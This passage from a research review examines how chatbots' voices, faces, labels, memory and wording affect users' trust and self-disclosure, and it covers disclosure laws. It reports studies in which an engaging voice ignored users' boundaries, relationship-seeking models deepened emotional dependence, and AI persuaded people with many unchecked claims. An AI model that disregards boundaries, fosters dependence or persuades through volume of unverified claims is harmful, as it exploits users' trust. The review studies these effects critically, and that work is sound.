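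But the researchers measured intentions rather than behavior. They also did not assign people their beliefs about machines, so those who thought highly of machines may have differed in other ways, such as how often they shopped online. The task also involved a card number, which a dishonest employee could steal. Someone might reasonably think that software has no use for a stolen card number and still doubt its advice about loans.

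Labelling content as AI-generated tends to lower people's trust in its accuracy. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that people rated advice labelled as human more reliable than advice labelled as AI, by 0.28 standard deviations. A label crediting both a human and an AI did no better than one crediting AI alone. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) studied 4,976 people in the US and UK. Participants rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or humans had written them.

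The machine heuristic also doesn't easily explain why people trust chatbots more than other software, since a search engine is as much a machine as a chatbot. *The Decision to Verify* cites a 2023 study in which people who used ChatGPT reported higher trust than people who used Google, although ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent. In another study it cites, people researching products with an AI search tool tended to accept the tool's first answer, even on difficult tasks where the tool was often wrong. One obvious difference between chatbots and search engines is that a chatbot gives a single finished answer in prose, while a search engine lists sources that may disagree.

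### Long answers, confident answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, which researchers can use to measure its confidence, but users see only the text. Participants read an answer with the model's explanation and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models.

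The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUC scores of 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o. Participants' AUC scores were between 0.59 and 0.60, about the same as the user's in the worked example. The models' internal confidence therefore contained information about likely mistakes that their explanations left out. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not significantly better at judging the answers.

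In a further experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations of three lengths that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Participants believed an answer less when it opened with a phrase such as "I am not sure". They believed longer explanations more than shorter ones, and believed a bare statement of the answer and the model's confidence least. But the extra text did not help them judge the answers. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

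This is the best evidence here that the text itself produces misplaced trust, because the researchers changed the wording and length while the source remained an AI. The evidence that people overestimate accuracy is weaker. To cover all levels of confidence evenly, the researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent of them right. A participant who knew that such models usually did better would understandably have overestimated their accuracy here. That objection does not apply to the poor AUC scores, which depend only on whether people rated right answers higher than wrong ones.

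Misplaced confidence also did participants little harm. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose their own answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82 per cent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33 per cent of cases, whereas the model had been right in 39 per cent of those same cases. Steyvers and colleagues found that when the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging whether its answers were right. Their own choices did not improve, because they did not know enough to correct the mistakes they suspected. Accurate expressions of uncertainty help most when users can look the matter up or ask someone else.

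### Thinking that the chatbot has a mind

If idealisation leads people to rely on chatbots, we might expect those who see a chatbot as conscious and able to feel to follow its advice more. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) tested this with 410 people in the US in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. Participants decided which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice came from earlier participants and was right about 62 per cent of the time, roughly as often as the participants' own first choices. When the advice conflicted with their first choice, participants switched 58 per cent of the time.

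Participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. The ratings fell into two groups, intelligence (which included memory and reasoning) and experience (which included happiness and fear). People who rated ChatGPT higher on intelligence took its advice considerably more often, while those who rated it higher on experience took it slightly less often. There was strong evidence that people who thought ChatGPT was conscious did not follow its advice more.

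People's reported trust did not match their behaviour. Those who thought ChatGPT more conscious reported more trust in its advice in general (a correlation of 0.25), but if anything they switched to its answers less often (−0.10). With only a questionnaire, the researchers would have concluded that seeing consciousness in a chatbot makes people rely on it. Warm feelings towards a partner may well raise reported trust without raising reliance, at least on factual questions.

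The study measured reliance rather than over-reliance, because following advice as good as one's own judgement does not reduce accuracy on average. It also cannot show that beliefs about ChatGPT's mind caused people to accept or reject its advice, since the researchers did not change those beliefs. Questions about country populations are also a poor test of trust in goodwill. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a capacity for emotion might matter more when someone asks about a relationship or their mental health. Idealisation also seems most likely in those conversations.

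### The same sympathy under two labels

Studies of empathic replies come closer to measuring goodwill. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separated who wrote a message from who the recipient thought wrote it. AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI. With accurate labels, the two effects cancelled out, so people felt equally heard by both, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. Kleinert and colleagues later found much the same for closeness.

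*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison of labels in nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional experience and received a reply written by an AI, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written it. Participants rated the replies labelled as human as more empathic and supportive. A student replication, *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025), used a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and still found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 originally, but even the replies labelled as AI averaged more than 8 out of 10 for empathy.

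Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that the AI label made almost no difference to ratings when the reply mainly showed an understanding of the person's feelings, but lowered ratings when the reply emphasised sharing those feelings or caring about the person. People thus seem ready to credit a machine with understanding them, a form of competence, but less ready to credit it with concern. When Rubin and colleagues offered participants a choice between an immediate reply from an AI and a delayed one from a human, many chose to wait.

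These results count against a simple version of idealisation, in which attractive prose and missing cues are enough to make a reader imagine an ideal partner. Both were the same under either label, but readers thought better of the partner they believed to be human. They may still have idealised that partner by imagining a kind stranger who had taken the trouble to write. If so, readers idealise a partner's goodwill most when they believe the partner is a person, and a chatbot they know to be a chatbot will benefit less from this than an online friend does. People who use companion chatbots for months might be an exception, because these studies mostly tested responses to a brief exchange.

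### Changing people's minds through text

If the missing-context hypothesis is right, people should be hard to influence through text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 text conversations, mostly about British policy, with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI.

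Ordinary people recruited online moved their partners' views by 4.7 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and elite competitive debaters moved them by 8.3. The AI models moved views by 8.2 points more than the ordinary people did and 4.6 more than the debaters did. Strangers can therefore persuade people over text. The experiments had no face-to-face condition, so they cannot show whether the same people would have been easier to persuade in person. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, which suggests that text itself does not make people much harder to persuade.

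The AI's advantage apparently came from how much information it could send. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over debaters who had trained against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. The slower AI also seemed more human to its partners, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, but it persuaded them less. This result is hard to reconcile with any account in which people yield to an AI because they imagine a person behind the words. It fits Steyvers and colleagues' finding that longer explanations are more convincing.

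Persuasion is different from trust, since a participant could distrust their partner and still be convinced by a good argument, or trust the partner and still disagree about the policy. But most people cannot check 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes, so being persuaded by those claims usually means taking some of them on trust. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a partner's claims that were false was barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the partner had lied or made things up.

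When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from human persuaders. Someone who reads a chatbot's case for a policy has months to hear the other side, but someone who asks about consolidating loans may sign the agreement the same evening.

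## How do voices, faces, names and AI labels change the outcome?

Many assistants can now speak, and designers can give them a portrait, a human name or a friendly manner. Researchers call these features anthropomorphic cues because they make a system seem human. A label identifying the assistant as an AI has the opposite purpose. Anthropomorphic cues restore some of what typed text leaves out, so theories about missing cues should predict their effects. Most experiments on these features measured either trust or disclosure but not both, and a cue that increases one may reduce the other.

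### Typing to ChatGPT or talking to it

Social presence theory predicts that people will trust a speaking assistant more than one they type to, and tell it more. The missing-context hypothesis and the hyperpersonal model both suggest that people will tell a speaking assistant less, but neither makes a clear prediction about trust.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. They also assigned participants to discuss a personal topic each day (such as what they were most grateful for), an impersonal one, or whatever they liked. This made nine conditions,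 and 981 people finished the trial.

People spent longer with the voices than with text, averaging 5.56 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one, compared with 4.35 with text. The table shows how the voice groups differed from the text group at the end, after adjusting for daily use and each person's starting level. A negative number means the voice group did better.

| Regression coefficient, compared with text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
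|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic (excessive or compulsive) use | −0.03 | −0.04 |

All six differences were statistically significant but small, and they depend on comparing people who used ChatGPT for the same length of time. Voice led people to talk for longer, so adjusting for time removes part of its effect. A company deciding whether to make voice the default would want to know the total effect, including that of the extra time.

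The advantages of voice faded as daily use increased. Among heavier users, people with the neutral voice socialised less with other people and had more problematic use than people who typed. In all conditions, those who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers did not assign how much time people spent, so a bad month could have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT. Every group used a chatbot, so the small average fall in loneliness over the four weeks may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

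To measure disclosure, the researchers had a language model score how much information, thought and feeling each conversation revealed. People who typed disclosed more than people who spoke to either voice. This exploratory result contradicts social presence theory and fits the other two accounts, but it doesn't help us choose between them, since lost restraint and careful editing would both lead people to disclose more when typing. Fang and colleagues suggest a more practical reason, that typing is more private in public places. On a crowded bus, the warehouse worker could type that she drinks before work, but she would be unlikely to say it aloud.

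They also suggest that people who read a chatbot's replies can imagine whatever voice and personality they like, while a spoken voice imposes one. This resembles idealisation in the hyperpersonal model. The trial did not measure what users imagined, so the idea remains a hypothesis.

The text and voice groups also received different replies. The text group had ChatGPT's default behaviour, while the voices followed instructions about personality. On average, 47 per cent of the chatbot's messages were empathetic in text, compared with 43 per cent for the engaging voice and 29 per cent for the neutral one. Some of the extra disclosure in text may therefore be a response to more empathetic replies. The engaging voice also ignored users' boundaries in 14 per cent of messages, compared with 3 per cent in text. Fang and colleagues think this may be because voice mode can cut people off before they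 finish a thought.

Comparing the two voices keeps the difference between typing and talking from affecting the result. People revealed more information and more of their thoughts to the engaging voice, but about as much feeling to both. This gives social presence theory some support, although here too the instructions changed the words as well as the tone.

The trial's only evidence on trust is a correlation. People who trusted the chatbot more at the end were also more emotionally dependent on it, whichever way they had used it. This can't show whether hearing a voice made anyone trust it.

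### What happens when users choose

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, the companion to the trial, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to search 398,707 conversations from ordinary use in October and November 2024 for emotional signals, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. Most of these signals appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text, whereas Fang and colleagues had found the most emotional signals in text in the trial.

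The most likely explanation is that users choose the mode. Someone who wants company may start a voice conversation, while someone who wants help with a spreadsheet types. Random assignment removes this difference, so the trial is better evidence of how voice affects a given person. The records are more useful for finding out which mode people use for emotional conversations. Familiarity may matter too, since nearly 70 per cent of the trial's participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode.

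Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the trial. If those who disliked talking to a machine dropped out of the voice groups, the people who remained were no longer a random sample. The result also depends somewhat on how researchers counted signals. Fang and colleagues counted them by message. Phang and colleagues counted them by conversation and described a more mixed picture, although the chatbot's replies still contained more emotional signals in text than in either voice.

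A more expressive voice doesn't seem to explain the difference in the records. ChatGPT's older voice mode turned speech into text, had a text model answer, and read the answer aloud. The newer mode processed speech directly and could respond in real time. The older mode produced slightly more emotional signals, though Phang and colleagues note that users may not yet have been used to the newer one.

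These records also help show whether a few users confide far more than the rest. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of the newer voice mode on at least one day. Most of them almost never triggered most of the classifiers. In the top tenth, the signals appeared regularly, and for a small number of people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. Among those who used voice on at least 14 days, the signals mostly stayed level or became less common over time, but they clearly increased for a few users.

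The man with the hidden debts could belong to either group. A classifier can detect that he is talking about a struggle, but not that he has told nobody else. The figures also come from exceptionally heavy users of one feature, so we can't use them to estimate how many of ChatGPT's ordinary users confide in it.

### Adding a face

Social presence theory predicts that a face will increase both trust and disclosure. The missing-context hypothesis predicts less disclosure, because a face suggests to users that somebody might be judging them. The hyperpersonal model makes no clear prediction. A user who types to a portrait can still edit every word, but the portrait replaces the partner they would have imagined, which could improve or worsen their impression of the chatbot.

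Older research suggests that a human-like appearance affects trust and disclosure differently. *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (Stock, Schlögl and Groth, 2023) cites work in which people trusted human-like chatbots more, but also studies, including one by Lind and colleagues and one by Pickard and Roster, in which people disclosed less to a chatbot with a human face. If both findings hold, adding a face could make the man more willing to follow advice about his loans but less willing to mention all of them.

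Stock and colleagues expected to find the same reduction in disclosure. They randomly assigned 178 people, mostly aged 18 to 35 and from German-speaking countries, to a chatbot with a stylised photo of a woman, a drawing of a robot, or no picture. The chatbots used identical wording and asked four open questions about what people liked doing with those closest to them, what they disliked most about their looks, what they feared most and why they loved someone. The researchers counted the words in the answers and scored them for depth, using signs such as shame or an admission of failure.

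The woman's face led people to give deeper and longer answers to the question about fear, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. It made no difference to the depth of the other three answers, and results for the robot drawing and no picture were about the same. Four questions and three pairs of designs allow twelve comparisons of depth, so one or two positive results could easily arise by chance. After a strict correction for twelve comparisons, the difference between the woman and the robot (p = .002) would remain significant, but the difference between the woman and no picture (p = .035) would not.

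Another result suggests that the face made people more concerned with the impression they made. People who saw it reported offering strangers their seat more often than people who saw no picture did (p = .006). The groups were assigned at random, so they had probably offered their seats about equally often. The simplest explanation is that people gave more flattering answers to a chatbot with a human face. The sender's part of the hyperpersonal model predicts this if people treat the chatbot socially. A face could therefore lead people to say more about themselves but make some of what they say less accurate.

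This is weak evidence that faces increase disclosure, but it does show that a human portrait doesn't always reduce it. The chatbot asked survey questions, and its portrait did not move or react to the answers. An animated face that responds to a confession may have a different effect.

### A financial adviser called David

Most products combine voices and faces with other cues. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) separated some of these cues by varying three features of a chatbot that gave investment advice. The chatbot had a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, was called "David" or "bot#156", and wrote in a warm, conversational style or a machine-like one. This 2×2×2 design produced eight versions. Each of the 1,256 participants followed a guided conversation with one version, received a recommendation, and rated the chatbot and the risk of following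 its advice.

The researchers measured both cognitive trust (in the chatbot's competence) and affective trust (in its goodwill). Social presence theory implies that the human cues will raise trust, especially affective trust. The hyperpersonal model implies the same, at least for the warm style, because a friendly opening gives users a good impression to build on. If people apply the machine heuristic, David should lose some of the trust they give to machines.

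None of the cues had a significant effect on either kind of trust, alone or in combination. They had only small effects on how human the chatbot seemed. On a seven-point scale, the warm style raised this rating from 3.71 to 4.00 and the photo from 3.75 to 3.95. The name made practically no difference (3.85 and 3.86). "David" was openly an AI adviser, whereas the researchers in the earlier experiment on disclosure had introduced "Sam" as a human.

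Participants who thought the chatbot seemed more human trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.59 for affective trust and 0.39 for cognitive trust. Reani and colleagues treat this as evidence that cues affect trust by making the chatbot seem more human. But the experiment randomised only the cues, not how human the chatbot seemed to each participant. Participants rated human-likeness and trust in the same questionnaire, so someone who liked the chatbot might have rated it highly on both.

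The absence of an effect doesn't refute their account either. The warm style raised perceived human-likeness by 0.18 standard deviations. If the 0.59 correlation between perceived human-likeness and affective trust were entirely causal, affective trust should have risen by about 0.18 × 0.59, or 0.10 standard deviations. A study of this size would detect an effect that small slightly less than half the time. So the result makes a large effect of names, photos or tone unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

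According to the paper's abstract, anthropomorphism reduces perceived risk by increasing both cognitive and affective trust. The detailed results only partly support this. People with more cognitive trust saw less risk, but those with more affective trust saw, if anything, slightly more. Overall, people who found the chatbot more human saw the investment as slightly riskier (a correlation of 0.10). The link between human-likeness and trust was weaker among people who said they knew more about finance, so any influence these impressions have is probably greatest on the people who most need the advice.

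The study did not measure disclosure. Someone asking how to invest their savings has to reveal a little about their money, but in this study an on-screen guide suggested what to write.

### Showing the chatbot "thinking"

Before answering, some chatbots show a short passage about what they are doing. In *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in steps, this can be a record of the steps. Other passages describe aims or attitudes, such as being supportive. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, January 2026) tested passages of this kind with 234 people in the US.

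Each participant described a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them, and received a suggestion for each. Before the suggestion, one group saw a five-second statement of emotional support, which promised empathy and validation. Another saw a statement of expertise, which promised evidence-based guidance. A control group saw neither. The instructions for generating the suggestions were the same for everyone.

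| Average rating | Emotional support | Expertise | No thinking shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |

Compared with showing no statement, the emotional statement significantly raised emotional responsiveness and warmth, and the expert statement significantly raised understanding and trust. Competence did not differ significantly. The warmest version did not gain significantly more trust than the control, although social presence theory suggests that trust should rise with warmth. Some participants found that version's sympathy fake or patronising.

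The result fits selective self-presentation, with the designer choosing which qualities to present. It also bears on over-trust, because the expert statement contained a promise of reliable knowledge but the researchers had not given that chatbot any better source of advice. Yet one participant said the display "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources". People can't check such a promise in five seconds, but it seems to have influenced participants anyway.

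Still, trust may have increased less than the label "understanding and trust" suggests, because only one of the four questions under that label was about trust. The other three were about whether the chatbot understood the person's goals, needs and intentions. The control group also saw no pane and had no five-second pause, so some of the difference may have come from the appearance of effort.

Cox and colleagues did not measure disclosure. One participant said the emotional statement "let me be more open with it", but participants had described their first problem before any statement appeared. Testing the effect on disclosure would require a longer conversation, in which people could reveal more after the statement.

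### Legal duties to identify a chatbot as AI

Lawmakers in Europe and the US now require some chatbots to carry notices that they are not human. As of late 2026, the main rules differed in which users they covered and how often a notice must appear.

| Law | Systems covered | Notice at the start | Reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50, applicable since 2 August 2026 | AI systems that interact directly with people | Required unless the use of AI is obvious | Recommended in official guidelines |
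| California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026 | Companion chatbots | Required if a reasonable person would think it was human, and for minors | At least every three hours, for minors |
| New York's companion law, in force since 5 November 2025 | AI companions | Required, but no more than once a day | At least every three hours, for all users |

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2026 narrowly interpret Article 50's exception for obvious cases, which could otherwise have exempted most chatbots in the EU. According to *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), a summary by the law firm William Fry, the Commission says that people may know chatbots exist and still fail to recognise one. The guidelines are not binding, but regulators will use them. Companies that break Article 50 risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

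The wording of an AI label also matters. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists "You are interacting with an AI system" as an acceptable notice and "I am a digital assistant" as too vague. Under the guidance, a line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and a system must also identify itself as AI when a user asks. The guidance recommends repeating the notice, particularly for vulnerable people, who may forget during long use that they are talking to an AI.

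California's rule for adults is narrower, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of existing law. A company need not show a notice to an adult who opens an app that is plainly an AI companion, because that adult would not be misled. New York's provisions apply to all users, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. The attorney general there can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Manatt, *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*). Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that California's governor signed further laws in September 2026 to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions.

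### Do the notices change anything?

The EU rule aims to let people make informed decisions and "calibrate their trust in the content accordingly", according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. An AI label at the start can lower trust, as it did with service chatbots. In the trials by Kleinert and colleagues, the label shortened people's answers but did not change the share of disclosing words.

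AI labels can lower trust without making it better calibrated. In Altay and Gilardi's study, they made participants doubt true headlines too. A notice that he is talking to an AI doesn't show the man whether a particular piece of advice about his loans is sound.

The effect may also depend on how the notice describes the system. Cox and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which people rated a social chatbot more positively when an opening explanation framed it as a machine or as an intelligent entity than when the explanation used neither framing. A plain explanation might therefore reassure some users instead of putting them off.

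These experiments tested labels given at the start of an exchange, often to people who would otherwise have believed they were dealing with a human. They don't show whether a reminder changes trust or disclosure in someone who has known for months that their companion is an AI. None of the theories predicts much effect from telling people what they already know, though a reminder might matter to someone who has stopped thinking about it during a long conversation. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning reminders to users of a companion app, then recording what they disclose and whether they accept mistakes planted in the chatbot's replies.

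A three-hour interval may also be too long to reach most of the people it is meant to protect. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day with ChatGPT. Research they cite found that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots, which would still put that user under two hours a day.

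## Do memory and self-disclosure by the chatbot draw more out of users?

Memory makes a chatbot seem to know the user already, and self-disclosure makes it seem to have troubles of its own. Both change the user's relationship with the chatbot, whereas voices, portraits and labels change what the user sees or hears. Social presence theory and the hyperpersonal model suggest that memory will lead users to trust the chatbot more and disclose more to it, while the missing-context hypothesis predicts that they will disclose less.

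### How an assistant remembers

Talking to a language model does not change it, so on its own it starts each conversation with no information about the user. An assistant's memory is a separate set of notes. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for unwanted side effects of such notes, describes how this usually works. Software turns conversations into short statements about the user, either after each message or at the end of a session. When the user opens a new conversation, the software inserts these statements into the context, the text that the model processes before it replies. Many deployed assistants insert all the statements every time, while some systems search the notes and insert only those that seem relevant.

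If the warehouse worker has four drinks but tells her assistant she has "a couple", the assistant will probably put "a couple" in its note. If she asks a week later about her poor sleep, the reply will draw on the wrong number. Whether the assistant mentions the drinking when it uses the note could affect how much more she tells it.

*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) examined the effect of memory on disclosure using simulated users. Memory raised disclosure only through the agent's replies. The agent mentioned a stored detail, the user confirmed it, and the session summary recorded the user's reaction for use in the next conversation. When the researchers removed these mentions from a reply, most of the reply's effect on the user's next message disappeared. The loop is plausible, but a user who confirms that she still drinks before work has told the agent little that is new. Simulated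 users also can't show whether a real person would feel pleased or alarmed when the agent raised the subject again.

### Five days of relationship advice

The best evidence on memory and disclosure in real users comes from an experiment at Google DeepMind. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Everyone first filled in a long questionnaire on topics such as personality, life events and values. They were then randomly assigned to one of three chatbots. The first kept nothing from day to day, the second received a running summary of the earlier conversations, and the third received a profile based on the questionnaire. A chatbot with memory has information about someone and also got it from them in conversation, and the questionnaire group helps separate the effects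 of the two.

The researchers preregistered their main outcomes, committing to them before collecting the data, and corrected those results for the number of tests. They did not correct the results for the other outcomes, which were exploratory. The table compares the memory group with the group whose chatbot kept nothing.

| Outcome | Status | Result with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | Preregistered | No significant difference (4.18 against 4.16 out of 7) |
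| Self-reported disclosure, daily and overall | Preregistered | No significant difference |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | Preregistered | No significant difference |
| Comfort asking a chatbot for advice | Preregistered | No significant difference |
| Regret about sharing | Preregistered | No significant difference |
| Disclosures counted in the transcripts | Exploratory | Faster growth (p = .011); average 3.34 against 3.04 (p = .052) |
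| Plausible suggestions accepted | Exploratory | 0.48 more (p = .027) |
| Willingness to act on advice after the first day | Exploratory | 0.34 points lower (p = .003) |

Closeness and the reported depth of the conversations rose by 0.15 and 0.11 points per session on seven-point scales, but they rose in every group. Repeated use is the most likely reason. The topics may also have contributed to the increase in depth, since the researchers' list begins with the ideals of a healthy relationship and ends with an old hurt and a difficult conversation that the participant needs to have.

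Akbulut and colleagues counted disclosures by having a Gemini model split participants' messages into single statements and pick out feelings, opinions, personal experiences and facts about the speaker. The count grew by 0.16 per session without memory and by 0.25 with it. Combined with the averages, these rates imply a gap between the groups of about 0.1 on the first day, when there was nothing to remember, and about 0.5 on the fifth, as would happen if the effect of memory built up over time. But the difference in averages across the whole study narrowly missed significance after correction for the three comparisons between groups. The researchers also estimated 71 terms across 16 outcomes, so a few p-values would fall below .05 by chance even if nothing had an effect.

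If the effect is real, it probably concerns the breadth of disclosure more than its depth. The count gives a remark about a sister's cooking the same weight as the admission of an affair, and participants whose chatbot had memory did not describe their conversations as more intimate. The experiment also does not show that learning about users in conversation matters more than learning about them from a questionnaire, because the memory and questionnaire groups did not differ significantly in their average counts.

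The two personalised chatbots also had additional instructions, including one to match the user's tone and emotional intensity. On the first day, the memory group's chatbot had no memories to use, yet its users were already less willing to act on its advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the additional instructions may explain this. If so, the instructions could also have affected disclosure.

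The study measured over-reliance with a task at the end. Participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip and were promised a bonus for each one that was physically possible. They could open a window with 20 suggestions from an AI, half of them supposedly impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. Compared with the control group, people whose chatbot had memory accepted on average about half a suggestion more of the plausible ones, but no more of the impossible ones. Accepting a good suggestion is reliance but not over-reliance, so this result is no reason for concern even if it holds up.

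The task reveals little about whether users trust a chatbot's advice on private matters, though. Everyone saw the same prewritten list, which did not draw on anything the chatbot had stored. At least one of the "impossible" uses is possible, since people have picked deadbolt locks with paperclips. The daily question about acting on the chatbot's advice is closer to the relevant kind of trust, and on that question the memory group started lower and did not catch up significantly faster. The experiment does not support the prediction that memory raises trust.

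### Being remembered and feeling remembered

Memory also had little effect in a longer experiment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study in which 2,028 adults in the UK talked to a version of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly varied whether the model had access to earlier chats, whether people discussed emotional matters or politics, and how strongly the model sought a relationship. They adjusted relationship-seeking with a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to make some behaviour more or less likely. Relationship-seeking behaviour included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and gradual self-disclosure.

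Participants easily noticed the memory, rating it 83.6 out of 100 when the model had access to their chats and 33.0 when it did not. Yet Kirk and colleagues describe its effects as mostly null. Memory shifted participants' ratings of the AI about 3 points from "tool" towards "friend" and made AI seem about 4.5 points more conscious.

Relationship-seeking had clearer effects. Compared with models that avoided a relationship, models that sought one made people feel 10.3 points more understood and 2.5 points more comfortable sharing personal information. Among people whose model had no memory, the relationship-seeking models also seemed 13.2 points more personalised. A user who feels that a chatbot knows her may therefore be responding to its manner. This resembles the idealisation that the hyperpersonal model describes.

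The topic affected people's comfort with sharing more than the model's manner did. People who discussed emotional matters felt 6.7 points more comfortable sharing than people who discussed politics, and this gap grew from 4.2 points in the first week to 9.3 in the last. Average comfort across all conditions was 68.2, and relationship-seeking changed it so little that even the colder models can't have discouraged people much. However, Kirk and colleagues measured comfort and did not report how much people disclosed.

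The relationship also did not deepen as the hyperpersonal model's feedback loop would suggest. People felt less understood each week, and this decline was steepest with relationship-seeking models, even as people became sadder when conversations ended.

*Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026) found that when students rated a voice agent's memory higher than usual, they tended to feel more comfortable disclosing to it in the next session. The 24 students each spoke to the agent in ten daily sessions of about five minutes. But familiarity, enjoyment and comfort with disclosing also predicted later ratings of memory, even though the memory system stayed the same. One of the two questions about memory asked whether the agent "understands me", which is a question about rapport. Every student's agent had memory, so Sumida and colleagues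 could not measure what memory added. Users of companion chatbots interviewed for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) likewise linked a sense of ongoing memory to sharing more, although some also deleted conversations to control what the chatbot had stored about them.

### A companion or a stranger each time

People sometimes confide in a stranger on a train because they will never meet again. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, tested whether the same could happen with a chatbot. They had 127 people in the US hold two short conversations, a day apart. For some, the chatbot introduced itself as a friendly companion that would remember them, and displayed the previous conversation above the new one. For others, it introduced itself as a friendly stranger that would forget. Both versions asked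 the same questions, so they differed mainly in how the chatbot described its memory.

One conversation was about loneliness and lost relationships, and the other about hobbies and tastes. When loneliness came first, people felt more comfortable disclosing to the stranger than to the companion (about 5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.2). When hobbies came first, people were almost equally comfortable with both in the later conversation about loneliness (6.0 and 5.9), and they enjoyed talking to the companion more (5.7, compared with 4.8). Several participants said the easy questions had helped them open up.

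The missing-context hypothesis explains the first pattern, since people have less to worry about when their partner keeps no record. The second pattern fits theories of developing relationships, in which people start with safe subjects and grow closer. The dependence on order needs replicating, because each combination had only about 30 people and the researchers compared several outcomes. They also did not measure how private the answers were. People wrote more about loneliness to the stranger (86 words versus 73), but the difference was not significant.

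Announcing memory may have a different effect from using it. The companion announced its memory at the start, before users had benefited from it, whereas Akbulut and colleagues instructed their chatbot to use its summary without mentioning it. If the warehouse worker's first message is about drinking, she may find it easier to write in a mode such as ChatGPT's temporary chat, which does not carry the conversation into later ones. Memory may no longer hold her back once she has spent some weeks discussing her shifts and her sleep.

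People can also become careless when a chatbot promises to forget what they say. One participant said, "It wouldn't remember anything so I YOLO'd and shared personal info". The researchers had in fact logged every message for debugging and word counts, although they did not read them.

### When the chatbot confides first

People tend to respond to personal disclosures with their own, as they did in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues. They may do so because they feel they owe something in return, because they trust someone who has taken a risk, or because the partner's remark shows what it is acceptable to say. The first two reasons require a partner with something to lose, which a chatbot does not have, but the third could apply to any partner.

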